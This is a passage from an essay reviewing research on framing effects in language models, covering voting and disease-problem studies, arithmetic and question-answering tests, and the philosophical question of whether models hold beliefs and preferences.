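A much larger gap appears in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, in which Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine that every living person must vote for option A or option B. Slightly shortened, the rules were:

- First wording: if you choose A, you survive. If you choose B and fewer than 50% of people choose B, you die.
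- Second wording: if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B die. If more than 50% choose B, everyone survives.

Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 percent with the second.

Each wording leaves the reader to fill in part of the rules:

| Your choice | Majority choice | First wording | Second wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
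| A | A | You survive | You survive (implied) |
| A | B | You survive | You survive |
| B | A | You die | You die |
| B | B | You survive (implied) | You survive |

With the gaps filled in, the two wordings agree in every row. They differ only in an exact tie, where the first implies that everyone survives and the second does not specify an outcome. A tie among billions of voters is so unlikely that the wordings are practically equivalent.

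The two wordings may still not be information equivalent. A is always safe for the person who chooses it, so the main reason to choose B is to help it win and protect others who choose it. Whether this is worth the risk depends on how everyone else votes. If all voters read the same text, a wording that makes B sound attractive also makes a majority for B more likely. If the models' answers had been the votes, B would have lost under the first wording and won under the second. Some of the difference could therefore be a reasonable response to what the wording suggests about other voters.

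The model families varied a great deal. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25 to 35 percent, which could be chance. More than a quarter of the answers from Claude models chose neither option. Wang and Zhang give totals for each family, so readers can't tell whether newer models differ from older ones. In trials where a model produced visible reasoning, the share choosing B rose from 0.3 to 25.4 percent, compared with 5.4 to 81.1 percent in the other trials. Reasoning may well reduce the effect, but the two sets of trials seem to come largely from different models, which could also explain the gap.

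### Experiments that models have read about

The disease problem appears in many textbooks and articles, usually along with its result, and many of these are probably in models' training data. A model that gives the usual answers might be responding to "saved" and "die" roughly as people do, or it might be repeating answers from its training data, or matching the prompt to a famous experiment and producing the expected result. Repeating the experiment on a model cannot distinguish these explanations. The absence of an effect is also hard to interpret, because many of the same texts explain that the two versions are equivalent.

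*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduced PsyAgentBench, a set of tests meant to separate some of these possibilities. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, both the disease problem and a newly invented scenario about a logistics failure. Some prompts named the psychological effect under study, and others presented the question as a routine task. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose the sure option in the gain version than in the loss version.

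| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease problem | 2 | 62 |
| Invented scenario | 2 | 79 |

Without the name, the model nearly always chose the sure option in both versions. Naming the experiment had more effect on the invented scenario than on the disease problem, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model had only memorised the disease problem's results. The model may have learned in general terms what a framing experiment is supposed to show, and produced that pattern when the prompt named the experiment. Adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and independent-minded reversed the effect in both named conditions. But each row relies on a single scenario, so the difference between 62 and 79 may not mean much.

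The six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study showed large gaps without being told which experiment they were in. Unlike them, gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, which might explain the difference, but Bose tested framing only on gpt-oss-120B.

Familiarity may still have contributed to those gaps. After reading cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the sure option at least 96.7 percent of the time in every scenario except the outbreak described in terms of deaths, where GPT-4.1 chose it 73 percent of the time and GPT-4o 66 percent. This scenario is the closest to the textbook problem and also the only one that mentions people dying. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which difference mattered.

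Editing a scenario can reverse the framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examines one model, Jev, which returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. In the original scenario, the loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points on average. In an edited version, it lowered that probability by 11 points. Counting only Jev's choices would have missed almost all of the change in the original scenario, where it chose the risky option in 15 of 500 trials with the loss wording and in none with the gain wording.

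### Questions with a right answer

Framing can also lead models to give wrong answers to questions that, unlike the disease problem, have a correct one. For *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 arithmetic problems about two people, such as how many hours each spent cleaning over several days. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Some prompts included a question, such as whether Person A spent more hours, and others included a statement, such as that Person A often spends more.

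The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models. When they answered wrongly, they generally erred in the direction of the word in the prompt. The larger models were usually less affected, and letting the models reason freely before answering brought most error rates below 30 percent.

Only the questions come close to equivalence framing, because asking whether one total is more or less than another requires the same calculation. The statements add a claim about Person A's habits. That claim may explain an odd result for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which wrongly answered "more" about twice as often after a statement containing "less" as after one containing "more". If Person A usually spends less, "more" is a natural guess about Person B. Shafiei and colleagues also found that when they required models to reason in a fixed format, the models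 often calculated correctly but then described the first person instead of the second, which counted as an error.

FramingQA, a set of about 55,000 questions on law, finance, medicine and robotics, also mixes different kinds of framing. In one legal example, someone wants to sue a chain of shops, and the correct category is "courts". "Is this a courts question?" and "This is a courts question, right?" are equivalent, but "Is this a consumer question?" is a different question. Another version supports the wrong answer by adding that the customer was unhappy with a shop that has closed. That reason may be true but misleading, and in other questions a premise may be false. A model misled by such a premise has made a mistake, but it has not given different answers to equivalent descriptions.

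Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested nine downloadable models of up to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size. In the multiple-choice questions without an added reason, naming the right option produced more correct answers than naming a wrong one. The difference was much smaller in larger models:

| Family | Difference in the smallest model | Difference in the largest model |
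| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 60 points (4 billion parameters) | 34 points (27 billion) |
| Mistral | 60 points (7 billion) | 19 points (24 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50 points (8 billion) | 6 points (70 billion) |

Kim and colleagues emphasise a more dramatic result, that no model answered every yes-or-no question correctly for any case. But each case had about 63 such questions, so a model with a 99 percent chance of getting each one right, with independent errors, would get them all right in only about 53 percent of cases.

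Research on social bias can also treat different questions as equivalent. *DeFrame*, by Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), reports that eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters showed about twice as much bias on one test when the questions were negative. One of its examples pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", but someone could believe either without the other.

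### Changing the task

People often ask a language model to use its answer in a piece of writing, such as an essay or a social media post. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 15 countries on traits such as how interesting their culture is. The models made these comparisons either with no stated purpose or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the purpose significantly changed the choices in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing the question and 5 percent for changing how randomly the model selects its words.

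To control for option order, they asked each question with the options in both orders and, for the main test, dropped the answers that changed with the order, about a fifth of the total. Order therefore has a sizable effect, but that fifth can't be compared directly with the 37 percent, which is the share of tests that were significant, not the share of answers that changed.

Trhlik and colleagues also had the models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 50, including deaths averted, sums of money and changes to the AI itself. From these choices they estimated each model's exchange rates, or how much of one outcome it treated as worth a given amount of another. The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed with the purpose, but for a typical pair, the highest of the five exchange rates, one for each purpose, was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio exaggerates the change because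 it compares the extremes of five imprecise estimates. Between two purposes, the rates differed by a factor of 1.55 on average.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive, with significant changes in 33 of 60 tests about countries. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had 15. More capable models may be better at fitting their answers to the intended reader. That would not be a framing effect, because a Reddit post and a news article are different tasks with different audiences. Still, the study shows that a model's answers to bare questions don't reliably predict the preferences it will express while doing other work.

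Rewriting a story to stress different values also goes beyond equivalence framing. In *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), slanted versions of moral, medical and legal dilemmas reversed 28.6 percent of decisions on average in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the paper's paraphrases, which had no deliberate slant, reversed about 18 percent.

### Similar answers, possibly different causes

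Reasoning seems to help models more than it helps people, whose framing effects often persist after careful thought. Models make far fewer framing errors in arithmetic when they work through the problem first, and the voting results also suggest that reasoning helps. The large gaps between sure options and gambles come from models that answered immediately, and the newest OpenAI model among them dates from April 2025. These gaps are therefore weak evidence about the most capable models of late 2026.

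Framing effects in models may also have a different cause than in people. A model could reproduce the human pattern just by learning from what people write, without valuing gains and losses as prospect theory describes. The simpler explanation, that people prefer whichever description sounds better, applies more easily to models, since they can learn which words usually accompany approval.

Models may also have learned from people's writing what a speaker's choice of words usually implies, and may use that knowledge much as human listeners do. Researchers could test this by adapting Leong and colleagues' basketball experiment. One copy of a model would estimate how well a typical player performs, and another would use that estimate to rate a particular player.

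## Can beliefs and preferences be attributed to language models whose answers depend on the frame?

A language model that picks the sure option when it reads about gains and the gamble when it reads about losses behaves as many people do. Hardly anyone concludes that those people have no beliefs or preferences, which suggests a short argument by parity:

1. People often answer differently when an equivalent description replaces the original.
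2. People have beliefs and preferences all the same.
3. So answering differently under equivalent descriptions is not enough to show that something has no beliefs or preferences.

Critics have called language models incoherent because the models respond to framing, act against their stated beliefs or break the rules of probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) reply that people do all of these things too.

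The argument shows that framing effects alone don't rule out beliefs, but it doesn't show that models have any. A Magic 8 Ball also gives different answers to the same question, and it has no beliefs. We credit people with beliefs despite framing effects because much of their behavior doesn't depend on the frame. Helen, for instance, would save 600 people rather than nobody, however the choice was described. We would need similar evidence about models before crediting them with beliefs.

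The argument also gives us no reason to attribute the particular attitudes that vary with the wording. If Ruth has no determinate preference between the two programmes in the disease problem, then neither does a model that switches as she does and about which we know nothing else.

### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Interpretationism is the easiest account of belief to apply to models, because it requires only evidence about behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied it to chatbots. Smolin and Wilder built a test of whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its answers, without committing themselves to interpretationism.

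They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: the profile of a patient who may have chronic kidney disease.
- A party game: the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find them.
- Social science: the description of an experiment in which people in condition A may have scored higher on average than people in condition B.

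Each case turns on a yes-or-no fact that the model is not told, such as whether the patient has the disease. The models answered 16 questions about every case, each in its own prompt, and wrote out some reasoning before each answer. Three questions asked how likely the fact was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. Another asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 asked for a decision under a stated rule, with four levels of strictness and three ways of framing each level. One level looked like this:

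| Framing | Instruction |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Costs | Failing to screen a sick patient is twice as costly as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Accepting gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not |

If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. Screening has the smaller average loss when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which again means *p* is above 1/3. Anyone who cares only about average results should therefore make the same decision under all three instructions.

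Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single hidden degree of belief, *z*, lies behind all of a model's answers about a case. For each yes-or-no question *j*, the formula that links the belief to the answer is

log odds of "yes" = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × log odds of *z*,

where the odds of *z* are *z* / (1 − *z*). They estimate *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ separately for each question, and require *b*ⱼ to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. When a question asks for a numerical probability, they assume that the answers vary around *z*.

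Suppose *a* is 1.39 and *b* is 2 for the screening question. The odds of "yes" are then about 4 × (*z* / (1 − *z*))², because e^1.39 is about 4.

| Degree of belief | Odds of *z* | Odds of "yes" | Chance of recommending screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1/4 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 33.3% | 1/2 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 80% |

This model's working threshold is 33.3%, the belief at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no. With a larger *b*, it would switch more sharply between the two answers around that point. The formula is deliberately simple because a sufficiently flexible one could fit any behaviour with a single hidden number.

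Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from some of the cases and tested it on new ones. They inferred *z* from a model's decisions and used it to predict the model's probability judgments, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be about 0.5 by chance. Concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models. Predictions for these models also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and applied it to the remaining one. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

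Smolin and Wilder show the working thresholds of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. The two weaker models' thresholds shifted with the framing, and they often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the matching decision in another framing. These shifts were mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the shifts are irrational, because caution about bets could be risk aversion.

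A model could have a single hidden belief even if its threshold for a decision shifts with the frame. It may consistently treat one patient as more likely to be ill than another, yet make different decisions under each framing. Similarly, Ariely's students agreed that the keyboard was worth more than the trackball, but their prices depended on an arbitrary number. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models, too, can have degrees of belief, but not ones that correspond directly to probabilities. If so, the frame affects how a model gets from its belief to an answer more than it affects the belief.

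Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. A spreadsheet that calculates each patient's risk from age and weight, then applies whatever threshold we type in, would pass the kidney disease test perfectly, yet few people would say it has beliefs about the patients. The capable models are harder to dismiss because they also pass on games of deception and social science experiments, but success in more domains would not satisfy someone who thinks belief takes more than predictable behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply a more demanding standard in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, considering internal representations as well as dispositions to act. They argue that models meet key conditions from several theories of representation.

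The test also covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts, and it provides much more evidence about beliefs than about preferences, because the prompt specified the model's goal in 12 of the 13 decisions. A model could follow such instructions perfectly without having any preferences of its own.

### Breaking the rules of probability

Degrees of belief are supposed to change according to Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence and found that only some produced nearly Bayesian updates. With the others, the models seemed to rely on learned rules of thumb. These often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities do not describe the world accurately.

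This makes it hard to treat a model's stated probabilities as one consistent set of beliefs, but some of the inconsistency seems to come from difficulty with the calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins, gave models the exact probability that each family would produce each test result, and asked which family a sample came from. In one example, the correct probability for the leading family was 96.7 percent. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3 percent when it answered immediately and 96.7 percent when it reasoned first. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* also reports that larger and more capable models, tested before any training as assistants, update more consistently.

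A belief does not have to obey every rule of probability. Yamin and colleagues (2026), whose theory Smolin and Wilder build on, observe in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. The physicians in Tel Aviv, whose estimates for one patient added up to far more than 100 percent, certainly had beliefs about him. Chen and colleagues' findings therefore rule out ideal rationality in the models they tested, but not the minimal rationality that Cherniak thinks belief requires.

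### What a prompt's wording can tell a model

If models have learned what a speaker's choice of words usually implies, some of their responses to frames may be as reasonable as people's.

A prompt's wording can also be evidence about the user. Someone who asks how likely an operation is to fail may be more worried than someone who asks how likely it is to succeed. A good adviser might tell the first person more about the risks, but that person's worry is rarely a reason to give a different probability of success. Such evidence can therefore justify differences in a model's emphasis more easily than differences in the facts it states.

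Splitting the basketball experiment between copies of a model would show whether inferences from the frame can produce a framing effect. To find out whether a model actually relies on them, researchers could vary how informative the wording is:

- A coach who knows the league well wrote the description.
- A random number generator chose between "made 40%" and "missed 60%".
- The coach wrote the description, and the file also states what a typical player achieves.

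If a model draws inferences from the wording, the gap between its answers should be largest when the coach chose the wording and no other information is available. The gap should be about the same every time if the model is only responding to the pleasant associations of "made".

A prompt that mentions randomly chosen wording might look like a framing experiment, and Bose found that naming the experiment could greatly increase the gap. So the other prompts should also mention a random number generator, but one that chose something irrelevant, such as the player's file number.

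Even a model that passed this test might be wrong to trust the wording. Software writes many prompts by filling in a template, and if the template says "missed" for every player, a model can't learn anything about a particular player from that word. Researchers would have to compare real prompts with the facts they describe to know how much a model should infer from the wording.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) explain the effect of context differently, proposing that a model infers from each scenario which principle should govern its answer, so a small change can lead it to apply a different one. This resembles Zaller's account of survey answers, in which a question's wording affects which considerations come to mind. But Gu and colleagues examined only the models' choices, so they cannot tell whether the models made such inferences.

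### Neutral answers

Another defence of attributing preferences to people is that those preferences leave some choices open. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found signs of something similar when they gave 24 models the option of not taking sides.

Mahajan and colleagues compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the "stated" ranking, they asked each model which of two values it put first. For the "revealed" ranking, they looked at which values its choices favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. Each task had a standard version, in which the model had to pick a side, and another in which it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They measured the agreement between the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

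| Where the models could answer neutrally | Agreement between the two rankings |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Only when comparing values in the abstract | Much higher (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| In both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models |

Models chose the neutral options in 48 to 100 percent of the abstract comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so allowing them in the abstract comparisons removed the weakest preferences from the stated ranking and made it a better guide to the models' choices. When models could be neutral in the dilemmas too, many made so few decisive choices that the revealed ranking meant little. The available options changed what the researchers measured, but this does not show that they changed any model's preferences.

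A neutral answer also doesn't necessarily show that preferences are incomplete. Someone who wants to know whose secret it is before ranking honesty above privacy may have a firm preference about every particular case. The dilemmas supply such details, so neutral answers to them are better evidence of incompleteness. But the models lost nothing by answering neutrally, whereas the students at St Andrews who postponed choosing a headset risked losing up to £1. Developers may also have trained models to avoid taking sides on moral questions. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models answered neutrally in nearly all the dilemmas, which looks more like a general habit than thousands of separate gaps in their values.

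Researchers could test for a habit of not taking sides by improving one option in a dilemma in small steps, as in the test that separates indifference from incompleteness. A model with incomplete preferences should choose once the improvement is large enough, whereas a model with the habit might stay neutral however large the improvement.

### No memory of earlier choices

When people's values do not settle a choice, they can treat their past choices as precedents, but a language model usually cannot do this across conversations because it has no record of earlier ones.

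Filbry and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They asked models for the probabilities of future events, sometimes in separate conversations and sometimes all in one. These are some of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate conversations:

| Event | Probability | Related event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 | 3% | The death toll from that conflict reaches four figures before 2027 | 10% |
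| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins it | 55% |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% of it then | 80% |

The first row shows a framing effect, since the two descriptions are equivalent. The probabilities in the second row should add up to 100%. In the third row, the related event cannot be more likely than the original one, because anyone who controls 75% of a region also controls 70% of it.

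Filbry and colleagues tested ten scenarios for each of these three rules. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of probabilities that they use in every conversation.

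The rates for separate conversations probably make the models look worse than they are. Any difference, however small, counted as a violation, so random variation between answers would produce many violations. Also, in one supposedly equivalent pair, one question asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal voting and the other asked whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

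The results conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they may seem to, because concordance depends on getting the order right, whereas Filbry and colleagues' test requires the numbers to match exactly. A model can give a war between India and Pakistan a 3% chance in one conversation and 10% in another while still treating it as less likely than most other events on a list.

Consistent answers within a conversation are not strong evidence that a model has a settled belief. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students could match their second answer to their first by remembering it, and a model can do the same because its earlier answers are still in the conversation. Gu and colleagues warn that earlier answers influence later ones in this way, and recommend asking each question in a new conversation.

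However, a reminder does not always make a model more consistent. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of the 16 values into its standing instructions, then gave it the dilemmas again. The models' choices did not reliably move closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices consistently moved further away. It may be easier for a model to match a number from a few lines earlier than to apply 16 ranked values to a complicated story.

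The other policy that Sher and colleagues discuss is to keep what you have unless you prefer the alternative. A model could follow it without memory if the prompt stated what the user has now.

Although models lack memory between conversations, they might still hold something in mind within one. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a model had to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it. A person would normally remember her target, but the target implied by the model's answers shifted as the game went on, so its early answers apparently did not depend on a settled choice.

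Language models sometimes settle on part of an answer before they write it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes research in which Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Internal activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before Claude had written any of the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. By the standard used for people, this is something like an intention, because it existed before the answer and helps to explain it.

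### The model, the conversation or the character

If a language model gives an event a probability of 3% in one conversation and 10% in another, this is a contradiction only if the same subject gave both answers. Philosophers disagree about which entity, if any, holds the beliefs attributed to a language model.

| Candidate | Did one subject give both answers? |
| --- | --- |
| The model, meaning one trained set of parameters | Yes |
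| An instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation | No |
| A persona within one conversation | No |
| A persona that recurs across conversations | Yes, if the same persona was active in both |

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman deny that the model is the subject of beliefs and desires, because it behaves too differently across conversations for any single set of them to predict what it does. Goldstein and Lederman think we can predict an instance fairly well by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. The philosopher David Chalmers also ties the subject to a conversation in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to that subject. In his view, the same subject can continue even if the company switches to a different model partway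 through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model has to reread the conversation and form its own internal states.

Anyone who attributes preferences to the model as a whole must also say which prompts reveal them. Trhlik and colleagues found that even a bare question, with no stated purpose, was not neutral. When asked this way, all five of their models ranked countries in the Global North higher than they did on average across the different tasks. When the task was to write a video blog, all five models' rankings shifted towards the Global South. Bartels had the same difficulty choosing between two wordings of a survey question.

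Smolin and Wilder have some evidence that beliefs belong partly to the model and partly to the instance. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. But they could still predict a model's answers after one piece of reasoning from its answers after another, though usually less well than from other answers after the same reasoning. The instances seem to start from shared beliefs and revise them as they reason, much as people construct an answer from attitudes they already have.

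If individual instances of a model have the beliefs, experiments that use separate conversations are between-subjects designs, and no instance has contradicted itself. But instances are far more alike than any two people, since they have the same parameters and no history apart from the prompt. Comparing many of them is therefore excellent evidence of how an instance would have answered if its conversation had opened with the other wording. The argument from framing effects to missing preferences depends on this kind of evidence. So attributing preferences to instances removes the charge of inconsistency but doesn't show that the preferences are determinate.

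The inconsistency can still cost the user money. Suppose a company uses instances of a language model to trade contracts that pay $1 if the conflict between India and Pakistan kills at least 1,000 people. One instance sells a contract for 3 cents, and another buys an equivalent contract for 10 cents because the event was described to it differently. The company loses 7 cents whatever happens, even though neither instance revised its estimate.

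Beckmann and Butlin think personas should also be considered seriously. They define a persona as a stable character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. They cite a study of an internal signal that tracks which tasks a model favours. In the assistant persona, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" persona it is strong for phishing.

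In their own preliminary experiment, they took a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had begun presenting itself as a conscious being and altered the stored internal activity from its earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the change and a language model in all ten afterwards. Something besides the visible text was apparently maintaining the character.

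If a frame caused a model to change persona, its two answers could express the settled preferences of two different characters. A prompt that calls for a very different kind of writing might cause such a change, but replacing "saved" with "die" probably wouldn't. Researchers could check by measuring the internal activity associated with personas under both wordings. If the assistant persona is active each time, the assistant's own answers depend on the frame.

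We also cannot divide up the subjects too finely. If we gave each wording its own believer, no believer would ever be inconsistent, just as nobody can violate description invariance if every description picks out a different option. But then we could not predict a believer's answer to a question from its answer to the same question in other words, and for an interpretationist, such predictions are the reason to attribute beliefs at all.
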